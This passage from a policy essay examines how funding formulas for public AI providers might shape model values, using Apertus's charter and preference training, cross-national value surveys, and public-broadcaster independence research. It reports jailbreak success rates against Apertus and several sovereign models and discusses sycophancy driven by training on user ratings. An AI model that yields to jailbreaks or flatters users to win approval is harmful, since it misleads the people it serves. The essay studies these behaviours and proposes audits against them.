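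A funder can try to change this without dictating values, as Spain did by paying for ALIA's alignment corpus. Korea's 800 billion won for training data could have a similar effect, unless the winning company spends it on more general text. A funder could test how much the money matters by giving two teams the same base model and computing power, but only one of them a budget for human writers. If both final models were equally close to the commercial model, lack of money would be a poor explanation for the borrowing.

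## What values do publicly funded models show today?

Apertus is the best place to start because its developers, EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, published both the values they wanted it to have and the training they used to instil them. Both appear in the technical report that accompanied the first version in 2025.

### The charter

The Swiss AI Charter has eleven articles, which its developers based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus, federalism and respect for several languages. Much of it would suit a chatbot in any country, including the requirements to be accurate, refuse harmful requests, admit what it doesn't know and state that it is an AI. Under Article 10, the model should also avoid creating "unhealthy dependencies", which could reduce revenue for a provider paid by usage.

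Article 7, on collective decisions, is more political. It favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". If someone asked whether their country should abolish private health insurance next year or phase it out over 20 years, a model that closely followed the clause on gradual change would lean towards phasing it out, although another clause in the same article requires neutral information. A preference for gradual change also suits whoever already runs a country's institutions, including the institutions that fund Apertus. There is no sign that the funders asked for it, and Swiss politics adequately explains it. The charter has no clause on how to discuss the government or the model's own funders.

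The team asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article, and dropped those who failed an attention check. On average, 90.8% of the answers were favourable, 5.7% neutral and 3% opposed. The team's headline figure of 97.3% leaves out the neutral answers. Even the least popular article, on long-term thinking, got 86% favourable answers.

The articles were easy to approve of, because hardly anyone objects to accuracy or courtesy and respondents didn't have to give anything up. In a second task, respondents ranked the articles. Verified facts and sound reasoning came first by a wide margin, while collective decision-making, which sounds the most Swiss, was among the lowest. The developers conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values, but they surveyed only Swiss residents, and people in Belgium or Japan might have agreed just as readily.

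### A Swiss charter and a Chinese judge

The instruction data for Apertus contained about 4.2 million examples. Of these, 226 were questions and answers based on the charter, and nearly 299,000 came from WildChat, which had made a small Llama model more neutral about immigration in tests by Bhatia and colleagues. WildChat may therefore have had more influence than the charter examples on how Apertus discusses politics.

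The charter played a larger part in preference training. The team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to separate about 73,000 ideologically controversial prompts from 381,000 ordinary ones. The sorting was rough, as Qwen matched human labels 73% of the time and pairs of human labellers agreed only 66% of the time. A reward model built on Meta's Llama then scored the answers to ordinary prompts. For the controversial prompts, Qwen received the full charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9.

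The team averaged the possible ratings by the probability Qwen gave to each. If Qwen gave a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the score was 7.4. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs. To turn these results into a reward, the team compared each candidate answer with ten that Apertus had written to the same prompt:

reward = (number of Apertus's ten answers that rank no higher than the candidate) ÷ 10.

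A candidate answer that matched or beat eight of Apertus's own ten answers earned a reward of 0.8. Training made high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the instruction-tuned model. The reward is relative, so if all ten of Apertus's answers were badly partisan, a slightly less partisan one would earn the full reward.

Apertus and five Llama and Qwen models wrote the candidate answers, so many of the answers, and both models that graded them, came from American and Chinese companies. This matters because Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of the biases of the models they are built on. To check Qwen's grading, the team had Qwen make good answers progressively worse, with wrong facts, typos or bad logic, and tested whether the scores differed between versions. This tests whether Qwen can recognise a poor answer, but not whether it applies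 neutrality or consensus as a Swiss reader would. Swiss residents could test this by grading some of the same controversial answers.

The recommended system prompt also contains a summary of the charter, but anyone who runs Apertus can delete it.

### How Apertus performed

Apertus's developers ran dozens of benchmarks, but none of them tests sycophancy. A manual check came closest, in which testers asked questions based on false medical beliefs, such as "Why do wine baths cure colds?" The model mostly avoided confirming these beliefs, but it did worse in languages with little training text. This weakness matters because the model's public purpose includes serving neglected languages.

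The team ran the same safety tests on other models. The table includes four small European models built with public money and two small models from companies. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, ToxiGen measures how well it recognises subtly toxic text, and BBQ tests for social bias.

| Model | Builder | HarmBench (lower is better) | ToxiGen (higher is better) | BBQ (higher is better) |
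|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Public | 35.2 | 80.2 | 63.9 |
| EuroLLM 9B | Public | 6.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| Salamandra 7B | Public | 14.5 | 81.3 | 63.9 |
| Teuken 7B | Public | 45.3 | 56.8 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Company | 38.1 | 84.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Company | 16.2 | 84.0 | 72.9 |

The public models have both the best and the worst HarmBench scores, so public funding hardly helps predict whether a model refuses harmful requests. The companies' models did better on the other two tests, but they are also more capable in general. EuroLLM has the lowest HarmBench score, but its ToxiGen score is about what guessing would produce, so a low HarmBench score doesn't prove good judgement.

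Apertus scored poorly on HarmBench mainly because of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The 70B version complied with 10.3% of direct harmful requests but 36.2% of those that used human-written jailbreaks. Its developers chose not to pursue jailbreak resistance, because anyone can retrain an open model to remove its protections, and left that protection to whoever deploys the model. This decision about values resulted from the model's openness and had no obvious connection to the funding formula.

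Apertus also scored lower than some foreign models on a test of more than 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Swiss geography, history, politics, insurance and social life. The 70B version scored 67.2%, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.3%. Apertus was better than Llama at translating between German and all six written varieties of Romansh, for which the team had assembled about 46,000 training examples.

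### What changed in version 1.5

The July 2026 version trained the first one further, on 2 trillion more tokens for the 70B model and 4 trillion more for the 8B. Public AI reports that it "strengthens adherence" to the charter, now called the Apertus Charter, but gives no measurements. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the developers' model card, lists dozens of benchmarks, including several for safety and bias, but defers the scores to a later technical report. The list still doesn't include a sycophancy test.

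Apertus's guiding principles seem to have changed little. The system prompt on the *apertus v1.5* page of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, still calls for consensus and "gradual, careful progress". The documentation of the training data hasn't improved much either. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5*, an outside assessment, gives the public data summary a C for transparency, partly because the summary contains too little about how the developers used web crawlers.

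EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Bajour, a news site in Basel, now uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements. This use could expose political bias, because the journalists can check the model's answers against the transcripts and see whether they are too lenient toward politicians. Cantonal politicians don't control the federal money behind Apertus, though, so questions about federal ministers would be a harder test.

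### Home-grown models that know less about home

Apertus isn't unusual in being less accurate about its own country than a foreign model is. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, October 2025) compared eight sovereign models from France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden with two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama3-8B. It tested all ten in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian, with 100 to 227 questions per language from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams.

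| Language | Home-grown or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% | 45.9% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% | 81.9% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% | 37.9% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% | 47.1% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4% | 95.1% | 62.4% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o. Comparing an 8B model with GPT-4o is a little unfair, but the Thai and Nordic models also scored slightly below Llama3-8B, the American model they were built on. The extra training in local languages did not improve their scores on these questions.

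Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. For cultural fit in Norwegian, the Nordic model got 1.8 out of 5, while Llama3-8B got 2.9 and GPT-4o got 5.0. AI Sweden built the Nordic model, so Norwegian isn't strictly its home language. HyperClovaX did much better. It beat every foreign model except GPT-4o on the Korean questions, and evaluators rated its continuation of a passage from a Korean novel 4.7 for cultural fit, against 4.3 for GPT-4o's.

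The sovereign models did worse on safety. The researchers tested each model with 750 jailbreak attempts, combining ten harmful requests with 75 templates. Llama3-8B complied with 15.6% of them. The Thai and Nordic models complied two to three times as often, probably because fine-tuning had weakened Meta's protections. A public body that adapts a company's model for a small language would therefore need to repeat the safety tests, and a grant that covers only the language work may not pay for them.

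Most of these sovereign models come from companies, so the results are better evidence about models labelled "sovereign" than about publicly funded ones. They also measure knowledge more than values, since a model can correctly state when Koreans celebrate Chuseok without reflecting any Korean attitude to family or authority.

### Do Chinese models have Chinese values?

Surveys of moral attitudes measure values more directly. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) compares how ten Chinese models, ten American models and thousands of people in both countries answered two surveys. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other consists of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or corporal punishment can be justified.

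They first adjusted each set of ratings to average zero, so that a tendency to give high marks wouldn't matter. They then treated the ratings as a vector and calculated the cosine similarity between each model, *a*, and each person, *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

A similarity of 1 means the model and the person have the same pattern of ratings, and 0 means their patterns are unrelated. For example, if a model's adjusted ratings of three actions were 1, 0 and −1 and a person's were 1, −1 and 0, their similarity would be 0.5.

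All 20 models were closer to the Americans on both surveys. On the World Values Survey questions, the average gap in similarity was 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the gap slightly. Like the Americans, the models rated statements about care highly and were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants were.

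Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that models reflect the countries that develop them. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site, then scored the answers on social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. For example, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. The researchers interpreted the Chinese models' disagreement as greater acceptance of hierarchy.

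The two results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Haslett and colleagues asked which population a model resembles most. Negru and colleagues asked in which direction the models differ, so their headline comparison used only the statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed. Suppose every model gives the typical American answer to 90 of 100 statements, and the Chinese models give the typical Chinese answer to the other ten. Across all 100 statements, the Chinese models look American 90% of the time, but on the ten disputed ones they look entirely Chinese.

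When Negru and colleagues included every relevant statement, Qwen still fitted the Chinese pattern, but DeepSeek departed from it on three of the six dimensions. The study tested only two models per country, so DeepSeek is half of the Chinese sample. The researchers also used the same four models to help determine what agreement with each statement meant, although human checks mostly supported the models' labels.

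Hofstede's framework doesn't explain the disagreement by itself. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used the same six dimensions but took its questions from Hofstede's own survey. Among the six countries compared, China was the furthest from DeepSeek's models, with an average difference of more than 40 points per dimension, and the United States was the closest. Two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, scored closest to Iran. Meta is unlikely to have trained Iranian values into Llama, so these scores probably reflect the questionnaire as much as the models.

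Haslett and colleagues have stronger evidence because they used 20 models, two surveys and direct comparisons with individual people. Chinese models probably have a small tendency towards Chinese attitudes and a much larger tendency that they share with American models.

### Political refusals, law and funding

These surveys don't measure political censorship. Chinese chatbots are widely known for avoiding subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, but Haslett and colleagues left out questions about political regimes because the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to them. A model could share American attitudes to divorce and still refuse to discuss the Communist Party.

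A refusal alone doesn't show that a government was involved. Five of the 20 models always refused some of the moral questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, and three of the five were American. Safety tests can also make censorship look like caution. Chae and colleagues included sensitive historical topics among the harmful requests in their jailbreak test, where every refusal improves a model's score. Omissions are harder to spot than refusals, because a fluent answer can leave out the most important event without seeming incomplete.

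Chinese law is a more likely cause of Chinese models' political refusals than funding is. Since 2023, China has required domestic models to reflect socialist values. The requirement covers both Alibaba, which earns its money from customers, and a state laboratory funded by grants. If their models refuse the same question, the law is enough to explain it. Funding would be a better explanation if only the laboratory's model refused, and only on subjects that embarrassed the ministry funding it. Comparing a Chinese model with a Swiss one can't separate these causes, because both the law and the funder differ.

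Researchers could also download the weights and run them outside China. Refusals that disappeared would probably have come from filters or prompts added by the Chinese operator, while those that remained would have come from training. Researchers could ask Apertus the same questions, since Qwen, a Chinese company's model, graded its answers on controversial topics. If Qwen gave frank answers about Chinese politics lower grades, Chinese government rules could have influenced the Swiss-funded model.

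### What changes along with the money

Public and commercial models differ in many ways besides funding, and many of these differences are large enough to hide the effect of funding. Legal caution is one of them. In an experiment on the small version of Apertus, the developers removed instruction data with unsuitable licences. The model's score on one version of a general knowledge test fell from 51% to 25%, while its score on a truthfulness test rose from 48.6% to 51.8%. A company with the same income but a more relaxed view of licences would have produced a different model.

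Scores also vary with model size. The 8B and 70B versions of Apertus have the same funders and charter, but their ToxiGen scores differ by ten points, and the smaller model did better. A ten-point difference between a public model and a commercial one is therefore weak evidence that funding affected their scores.

Shared training data can make models with different funders give similar answers. Haslett and colleagues note OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, which might help explain why its answers reflect American values. English text, which makes up about half of the web, is another likely cause. Staff probably matter too, since people who choose to work on public projects may have different convictions from those who join startups. The people who labelled controversial prompts for Apertus all came from ETH Zurich and EPFL, and they may distinguish fact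 from ideology differently than other Swiss residents do.

A high sycophancy score wouldn't show that a model was funded according to usage either, because OLMo and other open models were highly sycophantic without any training on live user ratings.

### How to isolate the formula

The most practical way to make a before-and-after comparison is to track one provider whose funder changes alongside a similar one whose funder stays the same. Suppose the first provider's model gives in to mistaken users 50% of the time before the change and 58% afterwards, while the second provider's rate rises from 49% to 54%. The estimated effect of the new funder is then three percentage points, which is the first provider's eight-point rise minus the second's five-point rise.

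This estimate assumes that the two models would have changed by the same amount if the funding had stayed the same. Researchers could check that by comparing how earlier versions of both models changed before the funding did. The Apertus team developed versions 1.0 and 1.5 while relying mainly on the same institutions for money and computing, so any difference in values between them shows how much the model can change without a new funder. The main cash grant runs until 2028, which leaves time to collect more versions before the funding might change.

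Researchers would need to test both the model's weights and the deployed service, because a new funder could affect the system prompt long before it affected the next model. When a ministry funds the model through an appropriation, they should compare the model's answers about that ministry with its answers to similar questions about a foreign ministry. If both sets of answers became gentler, the change would be a general one, and the funder would be a less likely explanation.

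Comparing two providers gives only two observations, even if each model answers 10,000 questions, so a new head of research at one provider could account for the whole difference between their models. A laboratory experiment could address this by giving 20 small teams the same 8B model, data and computing budget. Ten randomly assigned teams would receive a fixed fee, and the other ten would earn more when users came back. All the teams would serve similar users for several months and could retrain their models as they liked.

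If the teams paid for return visits ended up with more sycophantic models, differences in law, language or starting model could not explain it. A second version of the experiment could test political pressure. Every team would receive a fixed fee, but for half of them an official would decide whether to renew their funding, and the model would have to answer questions about that official's department.

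## Which funding rules could protect a public model's values?

The source of a provider's money may matter less than the rules that stop a funder from misusing it. The evidence comes from studies comparing how countries fund and protect their public broadcasters.

### Money or legal protection

Hanretty (2009), in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, tried to explain why some of 36 broadcasters were more independent than others. Nobody can track the decisions of hundreds of journalists, so Hanretty measured how securely each broadcaster's chief executive held the job:

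independence = 1 − (*T* + *V*)/2.

*T* is 1 divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays in office. *V* is the share of government changes after which the broadcaster got a new chief executive within six months. If chiefs stay five years on average and one change of government in ten brings a new chief within six months, the score is 1 − (0.2 + 0.1)/2, or 0.85. Switzerland's broadcaster scored highest, at 0.96. The BBC scored 0.89, and Bulgarian television scored lowest, at 0.27.

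Broadcasters with stronger legal protection had higher scores, as did those in countries with larger news markets, which Hanretty measured by 1975 newspaper circulation. Hanretty argues that a large news market produces journalists with shared professional rules, so politicians gain less by replacing them. Polarisation between political parties made no detectable difference. The result for legal protection is somewhat fragile because it became statistically significant only after Hanretty dropped two factors that explained little.

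The measure's main weakness is that a chief executive can keep the job for years either by being independent or by pleasing every government. Hanretty thinks the problem is small, since only 12 of the 266 chief executives lasted more than 12 years. But an obedient chief executive might also last six years, and the score doesn't measure the programmes.

The study also can't separate the effect of funding from that of legal protection, because Hanretty's index of protection includes the funding method. On that item, a licence fee that rises automatically gets full marks and an annual grant gets none. The item is one of seven in one half of the index, so replacing an annual grant with an automatic licence fee adds only 1/14 to the total, and the predicted gain in independence is about 0.03. The gain is small partly because Hanretty weighted the seven items equally, so it doesn't show that funding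 hardly matters.

A government can also weaken legal protection. Spain gave board members of its public broadcaster, RTVE, fixed six-year terms, a reform that Hanretty expected to raise RTVE's independence score from 0.49 to 0.78. But in October 2024, the government lowered the parliamentary majority needed to appoint the board from two-thirds to an absolute majority (Marius Dragomir, in a British Academy collection of studies, 2026). Critics objected that governing parties could now choose most of the board without the main opposition.

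*Public Media Autonomy and Accountability* (Benson, Powers and Neff, 2017) compared 12 democracies and linked the most admired broadcasters to four kinds of policy: multi-year funding, charters that limit government influence, boards at arm's length from ministers, and audience councils or surveys. The study couldn't show that these policies caused the good results, because it chose the countries partly by their broadcasters' reputations and collected no new data on programmes. In its own table, Norway and Finland were among the admired countries although they set their licence fees every year.

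A later comparison of 33 countries by Timothy Neff and Victor Pickard found that secure funding and strong legal protection for public media were correlated with healthier democracies, but public broadcasters' audience share was not. Nieman Lab's *Do countries with better-funded public media also have healthier democracies?* (2022) notes that healthy democracies may simply be more willing to fund public media well. The lack of a correlation with audience share is still a reason for caution about judging a public AI provider by its number of users.

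Countries that fund broadcasters securely also tend to protect them by law, so these studies don't settle whether money or protection matters more. But they suggest that a good funding formula needs legal protection to go with it.

### Longer settlements and independent assessments

A multi-year settlement replaces annual budget fights with a larger one at renewal. It can also leave an AI provider with too much or too little money, because computing prices and training methods can change a great deal in five years. A provider that runs short in the fourth year will probably cut whatever its users notice least, which could include writing its own example answers or testing for sycophancy.

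Sweden usually raises its broadcasters' funding by 2% a year to deal with rising costs. An AI provider would need something more flexible, such as a fixed budget for staff and testing, plus a separate allocation of computing hours that doesn't depend on the market price.

Funding also has to be protected after legislators approve it, as the American broadcasting cuts of 2025 showed. Finland offers a better precedent. Its government collects a special tax for the public broadcaster Yle and puts the proceeds in a fund outside the state budget. In the British Academy collection, Minna Horowitz and Hannu Nieminen judge that this keeps the money out of the government's reach, but warn that ministers can still apply financial pressure indirectly.

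An independent body can also make the first decision about the amount instead of politicians, as Germany's KEF does. The British Academy wants a similar body to recommend the BBC's funding for four or five years at a time, and another to oversee senior appointments. Germany's deadlocks suggest a stronger rule, under which the recommendation would take effect automatically unless the legislature voted it down and published its reasons.

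Assessors for a public AI provider would need to understand training costs, and many people with that knowledge work for companies that compete with public providers or sell to them. Deciding who should appoint the assessors is also hard. In the six countries Hanretty studied, parliaments appointed more partisan broadcasting boards than governments did. Hanretty had expected the opposite, because more parties have to agree on a parliamentary appointment. The parties seem to have shared out the seats among their own supporters instead of agreeing on neutral people.

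### An endowment

An endowment is a fund that a provider invests and draws on to cover its costs. The provider does not have to ask anyone to renew its funding, so an endowment offers the strongest protection from both ministers and users. The best media precedent is probably the *Guardian*, a British newspaper whose owner, the Scott Trust, supports it from an investment fund.

The obstacle to an endowment is its size, because a fund that spends 4% a year needs 25 times its annual budget. The Swiss grant for Apertus comes to CHF 5 million a year, so replacing it would take an endowment of CHF 125 million. If the project also had to buy 10 million GPU hours a year at an assumed CHF 2 each, it would need another CHF 500 million. An endowment could therefore pay for the people who decide how a model behaves much more easily than for the computers that train it. Covering salaries might be enough,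 because a team with secure salaries can refuse a gift of computing that comes with unwelcome conditions.

The investments can also create pressure. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest American AI companies, with the shares going into a sovereign wealth fund. If such a fund paid for a public AI lab, the lab's income would depend on the success of the companies it was meant to be an alternative to. A broad mix of investments would mostly solve this.

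### A levy on commercial AI

A levy would be a compulsory charge on AI companies, with some of the proceeds going to public models. In *Beyond AI and copyright*, a white paper for the policy group Open Future, Keller (2025) proposes a levy on commercial systems trained on publicly available information. Keller argues that these systems profit from work by libraries, researchers, public broadcasters and ordinary internet users, most of whom would never receive copyright payments.

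In a later essay for Bot Populi, Keller explains that companies would pay the levy when they deploy a system commercially, not when they train it. This would exempt research and the development of open models. Keller also warns that a levy couldn't fund public AI on its own and should add to direct public investment. On a literal reading, a company such as Proton might still owe the levy for using Apertus in a commercial assistant.

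How much an AI company pays depends largely on what the state charges for. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. A company with €10 billion in revenue and a €2 billion loss would pay nothing under a profits tax, but €100 million under a 1% charge on revenue. The burden of a charge on tokens would vary more. At €0.05 per million tokens, it would take 5% of a €1 price, but 50% if competition drove the price down to €0.10.

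With a levy, the provider doesn't have to chase users or compete with hospitals for tax money. However, the few rich companies that pay it have a strong incentive to lobby against it. The best precedent is Spain, which in 2010 began requiring commercial broadcasters and telecoms companies to help fund RTVE. In 2023, the government exempted the telecoms companies to encourage investment in 5G networks. According to Dragomir's figures, industry levies provided about 7% of RTVE's income in 2024, while the state budget provided half. The exemption therefore made RTVE more dependent on the government.

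Foreign governments may also object, since most of the companies that would pay an AI levy in Europe are American. Deccan Chronicle's *US Opposes Proposed Overhaul of BBC Funding* (2026) reports a similar dispute over the plan to charge streaming customers for the BBC.

Some levies aren't meant to provide steady income. *Australia to tax Meta if it doesn't pay news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Australia designed its proposed levy on Google and Meta to push them into deals with publishers. If it works, it may raise very little. Companies may also want something in return for paying a levy. Arthur Mensch, CEO of the French AI company Mistral, has proposed a levy on AI revenue in Europe that would protect companies from liability for training on material accessible online. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the money would go to culture, so the plan wouldn't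 fund a public model.

The effect on a model's values would depend on how visible the payers are to the provider. If a provider had to negotiate with Google each year, its staff might hesitate to let the model recommend a rival's product. If the tax authority collected the money and paid it into a general fund, no company could threaten to withhold its share. Companies could still punish a provider by lobbying for a lower rate, but that is slower and more public.

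### Several payers with capped shares

A provider could refuse to take more than, say, 25% of its income from any one payer, so that no payer could close it down alone by withdrawing its money. The cap would have to count all of a government's ministries as one payer, since a prime minister could otherwise coordinate them.

A cap on the largest payer's share makes income less predictable. Suppose many small payers contribute €30 million, which allows the largest payer to give €10 million. If the small contributions fall to €24 million, the largest payer may give only €8 million, so the provider loses €8 million instead of €6 million. Applying the cap to a five-year average would reduce the immediate loss.

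No public broadcaster offers a clear precedent for such a cap. American public television has many funders, and its experience shows why limiting each funder's share of total income isn't enough. Benson and colleagues describe a 2012 series about the economy, sponsored by Dow Chemical, that closely followed the company's business interests. A year later, Lockheed Martin, which makes drones, paid for a documentary about drones. In 2014, a foundation whose billionaire founder was campaigning against public pensions paid for a series on the problems such pensions cause. Each sponsor provided a small part of the network's income but had a large stake in one programme.

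A bank might provide only 2% of a lab's budget but all the example answers about debt in its training data. A sensible cap on any one funder's share would therefore apply to each subject and each stage of training as well as to the whole budget. Even then, a provider's staff may be nervous about the subjects that matter to each of its funders.

### Payment for a basket of results

A funder could instead address the multitask problem by paying for several results, including audited accuracy and candour. In the earlier numerical example, a bonus for approval alone reduced candour, but a bonus of 0.5 for both would raise each from 0.67 to 1.

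A funding formula that averages scores for usage and accuracy lets popularity make up for errors. If each counts for half, a provider that scores 90 for usage and 50 for accuracy gets 70 overall, the same as one that scores 60 and 80. The funder could prevent this by setting a minimum accuracy score of 70 and paying nothing for usage to providers that score below it.

Broadcasting has precedents for the audit, though not for tying pay to it. Norway's broadcaster reports each year on how it met its obligations, but the media authority that receives the report can't intervene in programmes. A German reform treaty provides for a Media Council of seven independent experts to judge whether public broadcasters fulfil their remit.

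Whoever writes the accuracy test gains power over the model. Questions about chemistry cause little trouble, but the scoring of a question about whether a minister's policy worked could favour the minister's view. Independent examiners should write the questions, keep them secret until after the test, and replace them each time. They should also include paired questions from users with opposing opinions. The funder could start by tying only a tenth of the provider's income to the basket, since Norwegian universities responded to a much smaller share.

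### Keeping usage data out of training

Under any of these formulas, a provider can protect its model with an internal rule that lets managers use query counts, return visits and ratings to plan capacity and argue for funding, but forbids anyone to use them as a training reward. This stops the payment rule from influencing the model through training rewards, where the experiments found the most serious harm.

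To work, the rule would have to cover less obvious ways that user approval can shape a model. A team that never trains on ratings can still release whichever version users rated highest, or use popular conversations as examples for instruction tuning. The rule should forbid both but still allow staff to read complaints and correct mistakes.

An auditor could check compliance using published records, which should include training data labelled with the source of each example. The auditor could also pose as an ordinary user, give a thumbs-up to answers containing some odd but harmless phrase, and later search the training data for it. If the phrase appeared among the preferred answers, ratings would probably have leaked into training. A provider can't publish its users' conversations because of privacy, but it could let the auditor search them on the provider's computers.

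The provider should also publish every part of the reward and its weight. Suppose the published reward is 70% accuracy and 30% clarity. An answer that scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.6 for clarity should earn 0.74. If the training log shows 0.84, the extra 0.10 is unexplained. The auditor could then check whether such additions go mainly to answers that users liked.

Checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in training, would show when its behaviour changed, as they did for OLMo 3. An auditor could also repeat a short stretch of training from one checkpoint, using the published data and reward. If several repeats all produced a model that flattered users less than the released one, the published record would probably be incomplete.

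A provider could pass this audit and still have a sycophantic model, because flattery can also come from borrowed example answers or from data that looks harmless. The audit would therefore also need to test the finished model's behaviour. It would need a record of which versions managers considered for release, how each performed, and why they chose the one they did.

The system prompt needs its own record too. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, proposes a public store of prompts with a named source and a change log for every version. A small pilot tested only one model on one set of 50 short scenarios about streets and public spaces, each requiring a choice between priorities. The model proposed a compromise 24% of the time with a prompt by a single author, and about half the time with prompts from the shared collection. Its weights stayed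 the same throughout, so an audit that ignored prompts could miss a large change in a model's priorities.

No provider seems to have tested the whole rule. A provider could keep to it most easily under a fixed funding settlement, because a model trained under the rule would probably be less popular than a rival trained on ratings.

### Protected from everyone

A provider that neither users nor voters can punish may serve the values of its own staff. AI researchers tend to be highly educated, and many live in a few cities and know one another. They could unknowingly train a model to treat their own opinions as common sense. Ratings and elections are crude, but an institution can learn from them when it has lost touch with people unlike its employees. An endowment with a self-appointing board would remove both signals.

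This is a serious objection, and independence from politicians doesn't resolve it. Hanretty's highest-scoring broadcasters have secure chief executives but may still treat some viewers unfairly. Benson and colleagues cite an inquiry into British public television whose members feared that the BBC was coming to serve wealthy, articulate people very well and others less well.

A published charter helps because outsiders can compare the model's answers with it, but it has to be specific. After 2008, New Zealand replaced the charter of its public television company with vaguer wording, which made the company easier for governments to steer, according to the media scholar Peter Thompson. Vague wording also gives staff freedom to steer the model. Apertus's charter, for example, asks for both neutral information and gradual change, and the developers decide what happens when these conflict. Worked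 examples of hard cases would leave them less discretion.

Citizen panels could write or approve those examples. The British Academy recommends citizens' assemblies for the BBC, and German broadcasters already have councils with members from unions, churches, universities and other groups. In Mushkani's pilot, 12 people from groups such as seniors and disabled people rated the outputs for acceptability. The average rating was 4.35 out of 7 when a single author wrote the prompt and 5.48 when representative organisations could block prompts they considered harmful. The result is encouraging, but 12 people are far too few to represent a city.

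Random selection keeps staff from choosing a friendly panel, but it can miss small groups. If one person in 200 speaks a particular language, about 61% of random panels of 100 will include no one who speaks it. A panel for a multilingual model would need seats reserved for speakers of less common languages. Its members should also see answers from several models without knowing who made them, or they may approve whatever the experts recommend.

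Open weights let people who dislike a model's values change them. A town council could adapt Apertus to its own needs without having to persuade its developers. But most people can't retrain a model, so this mainly helps organisations with money and technical staff.

If a public model lectures its users, they can switch to a competitor. But competition protects against staff bias only if the provider notices that people are leaving, and if funding falls with usage, the provider is again under pressure to make its model flatter users. One compromise would be for a large fall in usage to trigger an independent review, but not an automatic funding cut. The reviewers might find that the model had become preachy or useless, or that users had gone to a rival that agreed with everything they said.

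The objection is strongest against a permanent endowment and weaker against a five-year settlement that ends with a public review. Some slow pressure from the public is worth keeping. A provider should have to explain itself every few years to people who have read its charter and tested its model, but it shouldn't have to worry about how each user or minister reacts to its latest answers.

### Comparing the designs

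The table compares these options with the formulas that public services already use. Nobody has tested any of the formulas on a public AI provider, so the evidence concerns the pressure they are likely to create.

| Funding formula | Likely pressure on the model | Strength of evidence | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-use payment | Flattery, with the greatest risk to vulnerable users | Moderate: training experiments and the GPT-4o case, but no test of the payment itself | Keep usage data out of rewards and release decisions |
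| Advertising | Recommendations that favour advertisers | Weak: experiments show only that it is possible | Keep advertisements separate and audit the live service |
| Annual appropriation | Caution about the government | Moderate that politicians punish broadcasters; weak that coverage softens | Pay the money into a fund that ministers can't reach |
| Household fee with a multi-year settlement | Vagueness on divisive subjects, especially before renewal | Weak: inference from broadcasting | Independent assessment of needs; paired questions from opposing users |
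| Fixed-term research grant | Attention to what the funder scores; habits borrowed from other models | Moderate for borrowed habits; weak for the grant as their cause | A separate budget for human-written examples and for testing after release |
| Endowment | Drift towards the staff's own values | Very weak: reasoning only | Specific charter, citizen panel and regular outside review |
| Levy on commercial AI | Gentleness towards the companies that pay | Weak: Spain shows that payers win exemptions, not that content changes | Tax authority collects a share of revenue and pools it |
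| Several payers with capped shares | Deference on each payer's favourite subject | Weak: a few American television programmes | Apply the cap to each subject and training stage |
| Basket with audited accuracy | Training for the test; deference to the examiners | Moderate in other public services; none for AI providers | Secret, changing questions and a minimum score for candour |
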